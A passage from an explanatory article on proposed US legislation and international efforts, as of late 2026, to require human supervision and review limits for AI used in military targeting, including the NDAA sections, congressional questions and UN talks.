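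Section 1647 of the Senate bill covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force and understand the context. It would also create two tiers of systems requiring different levels of human judgement, a repository of failures, and training in how to question or override the software. Section 1653 would require a clear and accountable human chain of command. A future limit on volume would most likely come through the tiers, because the Pentagon could specify how much time and information the stricter tier requires. The text summarised by Just Security doesn't require the Pentagon to do this, and an officer with ten seconds per target can still be "able" to intervene.

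The House version would cover more of the work done before a strike. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee's text expressly covered operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The policy would need rules on testing, training, audit and human intervention. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change". He said that a conventional planning staff contains many specialists who check one another, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. Section 1524 would bring software like Maven under the directive,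 but it would not limit how many proposed targets one person may approve.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the full House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Negotiators then had to reconcile it with the Senate's version. In early December they had not released the final text but expected to do so within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), so it was not yet public whether Sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 had survived. The bill still had to pass both chambers and go to the president.

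### What Congress has not been told

Lawmakers have been writing these rules without knowing much about current practice. *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether people reviewed AI's work in the Iran campaign "and at what point", and whether anyone had verified the Minab school as a target. When asked whether a person always took part in approving strikes, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," and added that he wasn't looking for such detail (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

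Eight months after the letter, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still urged lawmakers to question Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. A cap on strikes needs figures on reviewers, review times and rejected proposals, but the Pentagon appears to have published none of these for the campaign. Some answers to lawmakers' questions may not exist, since Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting.

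### The UN exchanges of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, open to governments and other groups. For these talks, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had rules on reliable data, traceable outputs and meaningful human control, including control over speed and scale. The groups also called on governments to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force.

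This demand is much broader than a cap. It would stop an army from using AI-generated target lists even if it had plenty of reviewers, though it might allow software that only searches for schools near a target. Human Rights Watch separately asked states to develop common practices for testing, audits and reviews after strikes, which could include several of the controls described here. It also demanded that systems stay within users' "cognitive capacities". It didn't specify a number, but armies could derive one by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

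Governments had already signed several declarations on responsible military AI, which Human Rights Watch criticises as too abstract. It is unclear whether any government in Geneva supported a limit on speed or volume. The ICRC has proposed such a limit only for autonomous weapons.

### The fear of losing speed

The main objection is that an army with limits would lose to one without them. Lyngaas explains the military reasoning using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes the loop faster has the advantage. Bill Bender, a retired US Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

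An enemy could also exploit a fixed cap. If ten reviewers may each examine 24 files a day, 200 convincing decoys would leave room for only 40 real targets. The army would need reserve reviewers and a quicker procedure for targets in open country or at sea, where few civilians are at risk. With those changes, the controls would mainly slow strikes in towns. Some of those strikes have real military value, so the objection still has some force there. It has very little force against logs and planted errors, which cause almost no delay.

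If both sides accepted the same limits, neither would fall behind. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide how much human involvement is enough. A shared limit on approvals would be even harder to monitor, because the time an officer spends on a file can't be checked by satellite the way the number of missile launchers can.
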